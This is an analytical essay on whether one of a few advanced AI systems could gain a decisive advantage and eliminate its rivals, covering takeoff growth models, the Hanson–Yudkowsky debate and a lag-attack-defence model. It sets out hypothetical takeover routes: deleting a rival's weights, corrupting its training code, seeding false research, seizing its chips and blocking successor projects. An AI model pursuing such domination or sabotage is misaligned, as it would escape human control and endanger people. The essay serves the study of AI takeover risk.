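# When only a few advanced AI systems exist: could one dominate and eliminate the rest?

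## What the question is and what would count as domination

Companies in several countries are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning artificial intelligence (AI) that can do most of the tasks people do. Some aim for artificial superintelligence (ASI), which would surpass the brightest humans in every field or even humanity as a whole. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2026) reports a marked rise in efforts that aim explicitly at superintelligence, including projects at Meta and Alibaba. If any of these efforts succeeds, there may be a period when only a few such systems exist. One of them might then use an early start to eliminate the others and gain lasting control. The outcome would also matter to people, because a single surviving system might find humans less useful, or more useful, than several systems that have to deal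 with each other would.

### Three systems, one of them ahead

Suppose three AI systems, A, B and C, have different goals and run in different data centres, and A is three months ahead of B and C in ability. What could happen next?

A three-month lead for A might change very little. A could do well for a quarter before B and C catch up, and the three would then carry on side by side. But A could also spend the three months on AI research, become more capable, and then do the research even faster. Shulman (2011), writing about states that start such a process, pointed out that rivals a few months behind on the calendar might be many technological generations behind in practice. A could then attack while B and C are unprepared, or make a deal with B to shut out C.

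B and C could pool their resources against A, or one of them could try to wreck A's data centres before the three months are up. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) similarly argues that an American crash programme to build superintelligence would need a facility that satellites could easily spot, and that China would be unlikely to wait passively for the result. All three systems may also still have human owners, who could forbid or order any of these actions.

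How much a three-month lead helps A therefore depends on whether A needs a week or a year to disable a rival.

### The basic terms

A *system* is all the running copies of AI models that pursue the same goals and act as one party. A thousand copies of A that work together are one system; if half of them began to work against the other half, there would be two. Whether copies of a real model do act as one party is an empirical question. A *rival* is another system with different goals, or a project that is about to produce one, so B is A's rival even while its developers are still training it. A *lead* is the time between one system reaching a given capability and the next one reaching it.

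An outcome is *unipolar* if one system holds enough power that no other can check it. It is *multipolar* if several systems each hold part of the power and none can remove the others. Some writers use "multipolar" more loosely. LessWrong's *Multipolar Scenarios*, a wiki entry on a forum about AI risk, requires only that no single AI or agent takes over the world. A world where system A could delete system B but has not done so could count as multipolar under the loose definition but not under the strict one.

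The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined two further terms. One is *singleton*, which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and can effectively control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

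This definition is broad. A sufficiently powerful AI would fit it, and so would a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, or a moral code that spread everywhere because it benefited those who followed it. Bostrom says a singleton can contain many independent agents with different goals, as a liberal democracy does. A, B and C could therefore form a singleton and all survive, if they set up a common authority that none of them could escape. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton. This is a much weaker claim than predicting that the first capable AI will eliminate the second.

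The other term, *decisive strategic advantage*, comes from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) and means a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. Bostrom writes that once an AI has this advantage, any attempt to stop it will fail. Until then, the AI might hide its plans. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (Takahashi, 2023) quotes this definition and makes it stricter by requiring the leader to have an effective countermeasure to every possible move by its opponents.

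*Decisive strategic advantage*, another wiki entry on the EA Forum, adds two qualifications. The advantage depends on circumstances, so a technology that would have let its owner conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also be much harder than destruction, because the winner may have to be safe from existing and future attacks. If A could ruin B and C but they could still ruin A in return, A would not be dominant.

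Participants in KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online reading group on Bostrom's book, discussed an estimate that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. One participant found this too demanding, since superiority over a well-chosen part of the world, such as its main armies, might be enough. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, replied that a 10,000-fold increase would still leave the team with a modest fraction of world output, and that a 1,000-fold increase would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. These are back-of-the-envelope figures from a forum thread, but they show how much the bar for domination depends on whether A has to outweigh the whole economy or only the part that could stop A.

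### Ways to eliminate a rival

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in *The Polarity Problem*, define an attack as any action by an AI that permanently disempowers another actor which has not mounted a defence. This covers a good deal more than physical destruction, and a rival can also disappear without an attack in the ordinary sense. In the three-system case, A could remove B in at least five ways:

- A destroys B. It deletes every copy of B's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), including the backups.
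- A disables B. The weights survive, but B can no longer act, because A has cut its power, corrupted its code or confined it. Someone might later restore it.
- A absorbs B. It takes over B's computers and data, or retrains B's model to pursue A's goals. The machines keep running, and an outsider might notice no change.
- A outcompetes B. It acquires so much of the electricity, chips or revenue that B's operators cannot keep B going. This need not involve hostility or break any law.
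- A prevents B. It stops the rival project before the project produces a working system.

Bostrom had this last route in mind when he wrote that an agency with a decisive lead could use its technological superiority to keep others from catching up. A commenter in the *Superintelligence 7* group argued that a leading AI could do this without attacking anyone, by interfering only with hardware to sabotage a rival project or contain whatever the project produced.

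To dominate for good, A would have to combine any of the other four with prevention, meaning lasting control over who can build a successor. That requires control over chips, data centres and the people who know how to use them. As long as someone else can train a new model, destroying B only delays the next rival, so a successful attack on every existing rival is weaker evidence of domination than it seems.

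### A market leader, a dominant developer and a dominant AI

People often call an AI company dominant when it has more customers or revenue than its competitors. Those competitors continue to exist, can overtake it, and can appeal to courts and regulators if it cheats. Even if A's developer had 80% of the market, B and C would still be running.

A dominant developer is a company, a government or a small group of people whose AI is so strong that no one else can check them. The power belongs to humans, and they hold it only as long as they control the system. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes a "Monopoly strategy" in which one project becomes a dominant developer by securing a monopoly over advanced AI. The dominant developer may turn out to be a small group within a company or government. Amadori and colleagues discuss possible "snap coups", in which whoever controls the AI overturns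 the political or military authority above them. An engineer could do this by planting a hidden backdoor in the system.

A dominant AI pursues its own goals, and its developer cannot stop it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse) lists takeover by an AI able to overpower humanity separately from takeover by the humans who control superintelligence.

One of these situations can lead to another. A market leader may earn enough money to build a system that makes it a dominant developer, and may then lose control of that system. But each step needs separate evidence. A firm with high sales may still be unable to disable its competitors, and even if it could, its AI might not do so unasked.

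### Why it matters that the systems are few

When only three systems exist, the loss of any one changes the situation of the others, whereas it would hardly do so among thousands. While A, B and C all exist, B and C can combine against A. If C disappears, B has no possible ally left among the systems, and if B then disappears too, nothing checks A.

A small number of systems also makes it feasible for each to watch all the others. Three systems form three pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. Close observation could help A, B and C keep an agreement, since each would soon notice a breach. It could also tempt B to strike early if it saw A pulling ahead.

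The third reason is that bad luck does not average out when one system defeats all others. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suppose that each new AGI has a 10% chance of being aligned, meaning that its values match humanity's. If a single system wins, humanity has a 10% chance of a good ruler. In a large population of AGIs, the law of large numbers makes it likely that about a tenth are on humanity's side, and humans might also gain influence by joining coalitions. They therefore tentatively judge multipolar outcomes to be safer, except in worlds with persistent conflict between AI systems, where humans could become collateral damage.

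The example works less well for three systems than for a hundred. Three systems cannot be one-tenth aligned, and if each independently has a 10% chance of being aligned, the probability that none is aligned is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. With a hundred systems it is about 0.003%. Assuming independence is also optimistic. If the developers of A, B and C used similar data and methods, one flaw could affect all three, and humanity would be little better off than with a single system.

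Takahashi distinguishes a multipolar scenario from what he calls an ecosystem scenario, and the two differ in more than the number of systems. In the multipolar scenario, one system could still technically become dominant, and only treaties, politics or the behaviour of other systems prevent it. In the ecosystem scenario, machine intelligence reaches a limit before any system can gain a decisive advantage. Many interdependent systems then operate together, and people can no more switch them off than they can switch off the internet. A, B and C belong to the multipolar scenario, where a takeover remains possible for as long as the situation lasts.

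Having a few systems differs from having one mainly in whether anyone can correct a mistake. Bostrom notes that if one state adopts a ruinous policy, other states may overtake it, its people may leave, and better-run societies offer a model for reform. A bad singleton has no other states to provide these safeguards. With three systems, some of them survive in weaker form. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, a forum essay, ends with the opinion that humanity could survive several human-controlled superintelligences if there were only a handful, controlled by a few governments. That opinion was formed after an online discussion, so it carries limited weight.

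According to *Paths to singleton*, a conceptual outline and not an empirical study, a multipolar situation may persist or may end in a singleton, while a singleton is very likely to be permanent. If that is right, the survival of A, B and C for ten years would not prove that they could coexist for a hundred. Any claim that several systems can coexist therefore needs to specify a period.

### What experts expect

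Amadori and colleagues sort expert statements about advanced AI into three doctrines. Two of the four authors work at ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on superintelligence, and two at the AI company Conjecture.

Supporters of the *dominance doctrine* expect the first mover to neutralise its rivals. They believe that superintelligence may arrive within years and that its operators will be able to control it. They argue that once AI does most AI research, even a small lead will keep growing. The leader would then use its AI to develop weapons and defences that make opponents helpless with little loss to itself, and could shut down all other AI programmes by threat or force. *The Free World Must Prevail*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Aschenbrenner, clearly reflects this doctrine in predicting that superintelligence will give a decisive economic and military advantage.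 A critical analysis, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), observes that at most one party could win such a race and that nothing guarantees it would be the United States.

Supporters of the *extinction doctrine* largely agree about the speed of progress but expect humanity to lose control of the superintelligence, which would likely lead to extinction or permanent disempowerment. Supporters of the *replacement doctrine*, a looser family of views, expect AI to take over some or most human work while states and economies continue in a recognisable form, so no one becomes powerful enough to prevail over everyone else.

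Many people do not fit neatly into one group. The paper cites Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, as a source for the self-reinforcing lead, as an example of the replacement doctrine, and for an estimate of 10–25% for the risk of catastrophe. It gives no count of how many experts hold each view. More important for the case of A, B and C, neither the dominance doctrine nor the extinction doctrine explains much about how several AI systems outside human control would treat each other. The first mover in the dominance doctrine is a state or company that commands its AI, and the extinction doctrine mainly concerns AI and people.

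### The kinds of evidence

No one has observed a world with a few superintelligent systems, so almost all the evidence is indirect. Arguments about leads and self-improvement can show which assumptions an outcome depends on, but not that those assumptions are true. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in a peer-reviewed article, *Against the singularity hypothesis*, that the usual case for explosive self-improvement relies on growth assumptions with too little support. Formal models of conflict and bargaining make their assumptions explicit, but their results depend on quantities nobody has measured, such as how long an attack would take.

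Ecology has real data on competition among a few populations, but the organisms it studies do not negotiate or redesign themselves. Economic models of human usefulness can show when an AI system would gain by trading with people, as long as it cannot simply take what they have. Historical powers planned, threatened and made alliances with everything at stake, but the cases are few and none of these powers could copy itself.

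Experiments with competing programs and AI agents let researchers change one condition at a time, but the test environments are small and losing has little consequence. Observing deployed AI systems comes closest to the subject, but none has held the kind of power needed to test a claim about world domination.

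## Arguments about whether a small lead can become decisive

Firms often launch similar products a few months apart, and the first to market rarely drives out the rest. Those who expect AI to be different argue that A could turn a three-month lead into lasting power by speeding up its own research. Sceptics reply that B and C would learn much of what A discovers, and that research may get harder the further A advances.

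### Bostrom's case for the frontrunner

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes the speed of AI progress as optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the effort and skill that go into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At the point Bostrom calls the crossover, the system starts to contribute more to its own improvement than outsiders do.

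According to *Superintelligence 6*, from the same online reading group as *Superintelligence 7*, Bostrom expects optimization power to rise faster and faster after the crossover, because a more capable AI is also a better researcher. He expects recalcitrance to grow little, so the system would go from crossover to superintelligence within minutes to years.

If the climb takes a day, A finishes it long before B and C begin, but if it takes three years, B and C begin when only a twelfth of that time has passed.

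Bostrom also gives reasons why the frontrunner might keep its advantage. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (Wu, 2022), a student dissertation, reviews these reasons and raises objections. Large human organisations waste effort because their members pursue private interests and pass information slowly, whereas the parts of an AI system could all work for the same goal. An AI system also has no disloyal employees to sell its secrets. A rival that discovers the frontrunner's method may need new equipment or a new design before it can copy it. Finally, people with overwhelming power may hold back out of uncertainty or limited ambition, and these restraints might be weaker in an AI.

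Wu accepts that the parts of an AI system would never betray it, though whether this is true of copies of a real model is still an open question. Wu's better objections concern the rivals. B and C can make their own discoveries without stealing A's, A may not know about a secret project, and A may hit a bottleneck while the others catch up. A rival also needs less to resist domination than A needs to achieve it. Wu gives the example of nuclear fission. Scientists discovered it in 1938 and the first bomb exploded in July 1945, but even then the United States did not gain control of the world.

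### How growth changes a lead

A simple equation shows how capability and research could feed each other:

dA/dt = k × A^b

In this equation, A is a system's capability (not the system called A), t is time, and dA/dt is the rate at which capability rises. The constant k sets the pace, and the exponent b describes the returns to self-improvement. Suppose a system's research effort is proportional to its capability. Then b equals 1 if each further unit of capability takes the same effort, is below 1 if each unit takes more effort than the last, and is above 1 if each takes less. Bostrom's assumption that recalcitrance will hardly grow therefore corresponds to a b close to 1 or higher.

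Suppose a leader and a follower both obey this equation with the same k and b, but the follower starts three months later. The follower then reaches every level of capability exactly three months after the leader did, but how much more capable the leader is at a given moment can change.

When b equals 1, capability doubles at regular intervals and the leader stays a fixed number of doublings ahead. The leader is then 2^(lead / doubling time) times as capable as the follower. If capability doubles every four months, a three-month lead makes the leader about 1.7 times (2^0.75) as capable. If it doubles every week, the same lead amounts to 13 doublings and makes the leader about 8,000 times (2^13) as capable.

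If the ratio between two systems' capabilities stays constant while both grow, the absolute gap still widens. With the four-month doubling time, suppose the follower has 1 unit of capability and the leader has about 1.7. A year later both have doubled three times, to 8 and about 13.5, so the gap has grown from about 0.7 units to 5.5. This helps the leader if winning takes a fixed amount of extra capability, because the gap will eventually be large enough. It doesn't help if winning takes ten times the follower's capability, because the ratio stays at about 1.7.

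When b is below 1, the ratio shrinks towards 1. With b = 1/2, k = 0.2 per month and a starting capability of 1, capability after t months is A = (1 + t/10)^2. The leader is 1.69 times as capable as the follower when the follower starts, but only 1.09 times as capable five years later. The absolute gap still grows about sixfold over those five years.

When b is above 1, the ratio grows without limit. With b = 2 and k = 1/8 per month, the solution is A = 1/(1 − t/8). The first doubling takes four months, the second takes two, and the third takes one. At eight months the formula gives infinite capability. No physical machine can reach that, so the equation must fail before then, but the leader could already be far ahead when it does.

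| Time since the follower started | Ratio if b = 1/2 | Ratio if b = 1 | Ratio if b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.69 | 1.68 | 1.60 |
| 4 months | 1.47 | 1.68 | 4.0 |
| 4.9 months | 1.44 | 1.68 | 31 |
| 12 months | 1.29 | 1.68 | no finite value |
| 5 years | 1.09 | 1.68 | no finite value |

The first doubling takes about four months in all three cases, so someone who watched only the beginning could hardly tell them apart. Positive feedback of this kind is behind the worry about a runaway leader, but the leader pulls away in relative terms only if b is above 1. A constant ratio between the leader and a follower can still be overwhelming if the doubling time is much shorter than the leader's head start.

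### Yudkowsky and Hanson on local or shared progress

The equation treats each system as if it improved alone. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, and the economist Robin Hanson disagreed mainly about whether a system would do so when they debated on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008. They debated again in person in June 2011, and Hanson returned to the subject in 2014, according to LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*.

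Yudkowsky expected a local jump in capability, which he called "FOOM", that would leave an AI far smarter than anything else around. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* records that he expected the jump to take weeks or hours.

In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to reinvesting the interest on a bond. An investor who spends the interest gets the same amount every year, while one who uses it to buy more bonds gets exponential growth. So far, human researchers have improved computers while their own brains have stayed the same. Yudkowsky argued that if the improving computers did the research, it would be odd for progress to stay on its old curve. He thought the process should either die out quickly or explode, and that a smooth path in between would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength.

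One commenter on *Hard Takeoff* called this a false dichotomy, because the growth rate in such an equation can take any value. The commenter has a point, since outcomes can fall between a collapse and an explosion. For example, suppose capability at first doubles every four months and then grows a thousandfold. By then, the doubling time is about eight months if b = 0.9 and about two months if b = 1.1. If the leader is three months ahead when the follower has grown a thousandfold, the leader is about 1.3 times as capable as the follower in the first case and about 3 times as capable in the second.

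Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could predict the course of a takeoff with mathematics. Another commenter asked how he could then rule out a gradual one. He replied that one can estimate how small a target is without knowing exactly where an object will go. On this view, humans could keep up only within a narrow range of speeds, and an AI is likely to improve either more slowly or more quickly than that. The argument depends on how wide the range of plausible growth rates is, which is what the two sides dispute.

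Yudkowsky also argued that an AI's progress could speed up suddenly if it gained more hardware. An AI running on a thousand processors might need fifty years to make its planned changes, but it could take over poorly defended computers on the internet or rent more. He guessed that 10,000 times the computing power might make it improve only ten times faster, but every later improvement would benefit from the extra machines. He compared this to a pile of uranium, in which the same physical process dies out if the pile is small and becomes a chain reaction if it is larger.

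Yudkowsky argued that improvements, and the further improvements they led to, would mostly stay with the system where they arose, because different AIs could not easily exchange what they had learned. Two AIs that see an apple for the first time may each form a concept of it, but they store the concept in different ways. Code improvements are also hard to share, since an AI can change its own program much more easily than it can adapt the change for a system with another design and sell it. In 2008, AI researchers used very different designs and shared little beyond raw data and a few popular algorithms.

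Hanson answered that academic researchers have little incentive to share, but that commercial developers do. He distinguished a system's architecture (its basic design) from its content (the many small parts that make it useful). If AIs improve mainly by accumulating content and developers follow common standards, developers can buy and copy much of what they need from each other. The AI industry as a whole might then grow very fast, but it is hard to imagine one project far ahead of the others. Leaks would narrow the differences further, and developers who feared losing the race could hold shares in each other.

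Hanson thought a local explosion would need a long series of powerful insights into architecture. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would multiply it by about a million, and he considered even this far too little. In his experience, AI research mostly produced variations on a few old designs. He also objected to singling out two quantities that speed each other up and ignoring everything that slows them down. Usually dozens of factors develop together, with several such feedback loops among them, and the result is still ordinary exponential growth with rare jumps to a faster rate.

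Developments since 2008 have favoured Hanson on one point and Yudkowsky on another. Most large language models are variants of one design, the transformer, so a published improvement can help many developers at once. But what a model has learned is stored in its weights, which developers can't simply copy into a model with a different structure. A company can also keep its weights and best methods secret.

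Whether a small lead becomes decisive depends mainly on how much of A's improvement comes from work that only A can use. Suppose A has 17 units of capability and B has 10. If both gain 100 units from published research, A has 117 and B has 110, so the ratio falls from 1.7 to about 1.06. If A instead gains the 100 units through secret research, it has 117 and B still has 10. Private progress would matter more with self-improvement after the crossover, because A's gains would then come mainly from its own work. Current measurements of how fast ideas spread are therefore of limited use, since humans still do most of the research, change employers and publish papers.

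### A threshold that one system crosses first

A could also pull ahead without a steady feedback loop, if one small improvement made a very large difference. Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares take this view in their work on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book that includes a story about a single superior AI named Sable. They explain the choice on the book's website, in *Why did you tell a story with only one AI as smart as Sable?*

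Yudkowsky and Soares's main comparison is with a nuclear reaction, which dies out if each neutron leads on average to 0.98 further neutrons and explodes if it leads to 1.02. After a hundred rounds, 1,000 neutrons become about 130 at the lower rate and more than 7,000 at the higher one. They add that chimpanzee brains resemble human brains in many ways, yet only humans built a technological civilisation. They suspect that a similar boundary lies between current AI and an AI that can develop its own technologies.

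They also say that AlphaGo, the first program to defeat a top human player at the board game Go, and the chatbot ChatGPT each had basically no rivals when they appeared. Other companies were developing similar systems, but one product became useful, rather than just a curiosity, before the rest.

These examples are better evidence for temporary superiority than for permanent dominance. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that other developers later caught up with ChatGPT. OpenAI's head start gave it no way to stop them. Crossing a capability threshold would matter more if the system could then act against its rivals, which a chatbot could not.

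The comparison with evolution has a similar weakness. Humans took far longer than a few months to pull ahead of chimpanzees, and chimpanzees could not read human research or hire away human researchers. Yudkowsky and Soares do not insist on the threshold, and write that many companies might instead improve their systems at about the same pace. They say they told the story with one AI partly because it was easier to write, and they doubt that the number of AIs would matter much to the human characters later in the story.

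### Slow progress and hoarded ideas

Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes forecasts about AI, argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that a single project could dominate even without a sudden takeoff, though many people who reject a sudden takeoff conclude otherwise. He started from Paul Christiano's prediction that AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo put the chance that one project or AI could gain a decisive advantage in such a world at 30% or more.

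He reasoned from military technology, claiming that several times in the last 300 years the strongest nation could have defeated the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for instance, had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If progress becomes 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would give the same advantage as a 30-year lead did then, and leads of that length are common in technology.

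Kokotajlo used a simple model to explain how a project could keep such a lead. Each project discovers ideas and either publishes or hoards each one. All projects can use the published ideas, but only the discoverer can use a hoarded one. The project with the largest hoard therefore has the most ideas to work with, even if the others together discover far more. If having more ideas speeds up discovery, its hoard also grows faster than any other project's.

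Any such plan is vulnerable to leaks. Britain tried to keep its early industrial technology at home and failed. Kokotajlo replied that an AI company is easier to guard than a whole economy and has to keep its secrets for only a few years. He expected spies and leakers to work at roughly their present speed while research ran many times faster. He noted that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project but still took four years longer than the United States to build its first bomb. He also expected investors to fund a leading project through years without profit, as Google's parent company had funded DeepMind, so the project would not have to sell its discoveries.

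One of his figures is too high. In his example, a project's lead falls to six months, which he equates with 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution. If progress were 10 to 100 times faster than it was then, six months would correspond to only 5 to 50 years. The project would reach his 30-year mark only if progress were at least 60 times faster.

More seriously, the model treats a lead in ideas as if it were a lead in time. Suppose a project has 90 private ideas and the field produces 30 ideas a year, so the project is three years ahead. If the field speeds up tenfold, to 300 ideas a year, those 90 ideas give it a lead of less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the project would need 900 private ideas. If it produces only a tenth of the field's new ideas, it adds about 30 a year and falls far short. He later accepted that this was a mistake.

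A slow takeoff could still produce a dominant project if that project did a large share of the important research itself, because it would generate private ideas faster as overall progress sped up. If a project relies mostly on public research, its lead in time will shrink as progress accelerates. The dispute with Hanson about shared progress therefore matters more in a slow takeoff than in a fast one.

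### The length of the lead

Together, these arguments imply that A would need enough of a lead, good returns to its research, and short research cycles. It would also need chips, electricity, and enough time to use its new abilities before B and C catch up.

Some circumstances would lengthen the lead. Kaj Sotala, who blogs as xuenay (2016), thought that only one or a few AIs might exist for a while if AI required a hard-to-guess breakthrough, if it needed hardware that few could afford, or if regulators allowed only certain groups to build it. He thought a long period with just one AI was relatively unlikely because companies were competing. Successfully confining the first AI could also give other projects time to finish theirs.

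According to an analysis by Cotton-Barratt and Ord from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, a slow takeoff works against the leader because competitors have time to bring their own systems up to the same level, and because commercial developers would probably license copies of the first system for many uses. Licensed copies of A would become A's rivals only if they came to pursue different goals, but B and C could study them in either case.

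A's lead is measured against its nearest rival. If B is one month behind A and C is twelve months behind, A has one month to act. A developer with no hope of winning can therefore still prevent a single winner by staying close to the leader, though this gives everyone less time to make their systems safe.

### Returns to AI research

Past research can be used to roughly estimate b. While humans do the research, their effort is a separate quantity, R, and the growth equation becomes dA/dt = k × R × A^(b−1). If effort and capability both grow exponentially, b must equal 2 minus the ratio of effort's growth rate to capability's growth rate.

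If capability has doubled as often as research effort, b is 1. If it has doubled twice as often, b is 1.5, and progress would accelerate once AI did the research. If it has doubled only half as often, b is 0, and a system that did its own research would improve at a constant speed.

The two growth rates are hard to measure. AI capability has grown quickly, but so have the number of researchers, the money they spend and the computing power they use for experiments. An analyst who counts only researchers will find a higher b than one who also counts computing power. The result also depends on how capability is measured. A test score that rises by ten points a year looks like steady progress, although each extra ten points might reflect a doubling of ability.

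Scaling laws give some reason to expect diminishing returns. They describe how a model's errors fall as its developers add data and computing power, and each further reduction of the same size takes a multiple of the previous resources. But they cover only training larger models by a given method. They do not measure how hard it is to find a better method, which is what an AI researcher would be trying to do.

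Moore's law, the exponential rise in the number of transistors on a chip, looks more favourable to A, but Yudkowsky pointed out that the same data fit several explanations. Computing power may have grown exponentially because each advance made the next one easier, or because companies spent exponentially more on research and factories to keep the trend going, which would be a case of diminishing returns.

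Nobody has yet measured the returns when AI does most of the research, and Thorstad's complaint that the case for explosive growth has too little support applies here. On balance, the evidence weakly suggests that b is below 1. This makes it hard to defend a model in which A's advantage must grow forever, though it is also hard to rule out a few doublings before returns fall. A could still end up dominant if its growth levels off far above what B and C have reached by then.

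### Research cycles and physical limits

Even with excellent returns, A gains little if each round of improvement takes longer than its lead. Training a new leading model commonly takes three to six months, so A could complete at most one round before B and C reached A's starting point. If that round doubled A's capability, A would be twice as capable as B and C. If A could instead improve by 10% every week, it would complete 13 rounds in three months and be about 3.5 times as capable.

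Yudkowsky expected much shorter cycles. In 2008 he compared processors that perform two billion steps per second with neurons that fire about a hundred times per second. He concluded that thought might suddenly run at computer speed. Current language models are slower than this comparison suggests. Generating each token, or fragment of a word, takes a very large number of processor operations, and even fast models produce at most a few thousand tokens per second.

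A could shorten the cycle by changing the software around the model, such as its tools, its memory or how it divides up tasks. Developers can test such changes within hours. A system that kept learning while it worked might not need retraining. It is unclear how far such gains could go without a better underlying model.

New methods also require experiments, which need chips. A can write better code overnight, but building a chip factory or a power station takes much longer. In *Hard Takeoff*, the AI gets around this limit by taking over ordinary computers on the internet. That would help A less today, since the largest models run on specialised chips that sit close together in data centres. The most useful machines for A to seize would belong to B and C. Seizing them would give A more computing power and weaken a rival, but A would already need to be able to defeat that rival's security.

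These limits affect all three systems, so they do not necessarily favour the followers. A shortage of chips would slow B's efforts to catch up as much as A's efforts to pull ahead, and it would help whoever had bought the most chips beforehand. But the limits make a weekly doubling in capability much harder to sustain than a doubling every few months. With the same head start, the weekly rate would make A 8,000 times as capable as a rival, and the slower rate would make it 1.7 times as capable.

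### Turning capability into power

Being better at research does not by itself make an AI dominant. Among humans, intelligence is only loosely correlated with wealth and political influence. An AI might apply its intelligence more evenly across fields than a person does, but it would still have to act in the world, and many actions take time.

The quickest route would probably be a cyberattack. A could delete B's weights or add small errors to B's training code that B's developers might not find for weeks. Winning elections takes years, and buying most of the world's chips or hiring away B's staff would probably take longer than a three-month lead allows. A might confuse its rivals sooner by filling the research literature with convincing but false results. Formal models of conflict compare the speed and cost of such attacks with those of defence.

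A also has to divide its three-month lead between research and takeover. If it spends ten weeks improving itself, it has about three weeks left before B and C reach the level at which A began. During that time, B and C can use their own AI systems, which are nearly as good, to search for intruders.

A might also outgrow its rivals until they no longer matter, without striking a decisive blow, by reinvesting its earnings in chips and using the chips to earn more. But if every system grows exponentially at the same rate, the ratio of their capabilities stays fixed. With a doubling time of four months, A remains 1.7 times as capable as either B or C. Together, B and C have about 1.2 times A's capability, which could be enough to restrain A if they formed a coalition.

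This sum assumes that capability adds up across systems. Yudkowsky argued that it does not for minds, because a human brain has about four times the volume of a chimpanzee's, but four chimpanzees cannot do the work of one human. If the same is true of AI, B and C together might miss a flaw in A's plan that a single more capable system would notice. For tasks that divide easily, such as guarding many data centres or producing equipment, two weaker systems could still do more than one stronger system.

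## Models of attack, defence and bargaining between AI systems

A's lead is useful in a conflict only if A can disable B and C before they can protect themselves. Formal models of conflict express this condition by comparing times, losses and probabilities, and show how the result changes with each assumption.

### The Lag-Attack-Defense model

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein designed their Lag-Attack-Defense model for a leader and a follower like A and B. It has four quantities, all of them lengths of time:

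- Takeoff time runs from the moment a system comes into existence until it can pursue its own goals freely and is able to plan an attack or a defence.
- Lag is the time between the start of A's takeoff and the start of B's.
- Attack time is how long A needs after its takeoff to plan and carry out an attack that permanently disables B.
- Defence time is how long B needs after its takeoff to build a defence that would stop the attack.

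Count the days from the start of A's takeoff. A's attack comes after its takeoff time plus its attack time. B's defence is ready after the lag, B's own takeoff time and B's defence time. A therefore ends up alone if

takeoff + attack < lag + takeoff + defence

Takeoff time appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

attack < lag + defence

Suppose an attack takes 30 days to prepare and a defence takes 10. If B finishes its takeoff 60 days after A, B's defence would be ready on day 70, counting from the end of A's takeoff. A attacks on day 30, while B is still a month from finishing its takeoff, and becomes the only remaining system. If the lag is 7 days, B's defence is ready on day 17 and both systems survive. The outcome changes at a lag of 20 days.

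The rule favours the attacker because B has to make up for the lag as well as match A's speed. If attack and defence both take 30 days, any lag is enough for A to win. A also wins whenever the lag is longer than the attack time, however quickly B can defend itself.

### Uncertain times

Someone who can't put numbers on the three remaining times (lag, attack and defence) may still be able to rank them. A is certain to win in four of the six possible orders. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's example, a person who expects a lag of months, an attack time of days, and a defence time about half as long as the attack time might give those four orders a total probability of 92%. A's chance of winning would then be at least 92%, because A can also win in the other two orders if lag and defence together take longer than the attack.

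A more exact method treats each time as a normal distribution (a bell curve). Suppose attack time has a mean of 60 days with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 20, defence time has a mean of 30 days with a standard deviation of 10, and lag has a mean of 20 days with a standard deviation of 10. If each time equals its mean, B is safe because its defence is ready on day 50 and the attack comes on day 60.

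A wins if the lag plus the defence time is greater than the attack time. The difference has a mean of −10 days. If the three times are independent, its variance is 20² + 10² + 10² = 600, so its standard deviation is about 24.5 days. Zero is about 0.41 standard deviations above the mean, which gives A about a 34% chance of winning.

A thus has a 34% chance of ending up alone, even though the averages favour B. With a mean lag of 60 days instead of 20, the chance would be about 89%. The result is less sensitive to the assumption that attack and defence times are independent. If they had a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because both depend on how complicated B's software is, A's chance would fall only to 31%.

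### Why takeoff time drops out

Takeoff time cancels out only if it is the same for both systems. If A's takeoff lasts 40 days and B's lasts 70, A gains 30 days, just as if the lag were 30 days longer. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mention that such a difference could arise if making a system share human values adds constraints that leave it slightly less capable than a system without them.

The cancellation also requires that timing alone decides the outcome. Bostrom argued that the shape of a takeoff matters too. In his example, a project takes nine months to get from human level to the crossover point and three more to reach strong superintelligence. If it starts six months ahead, it becomes superintelligent three months before its rival reaches the crossover. In the Lag-Attack-Defense model, the leader's greater capability gives it no extra advantage, because a finished defence stops any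 attacker. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that takeoff would matter again if a much more capable attacker could break a finished defence. It seems likely that such an attacker could do this to real software, so the analysis can't leave out the growth rates that determine how far A pulls ahead.

The model also assumes that B starts defending itself only after its takeoff, but B's developers could begin earlier. In the example with a 60-day lag, they would have to start more than 40 days before B finishes its takeoff. Automated tools that find and repair software weaknesses could provide this head start.

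### Offence-defence scaling

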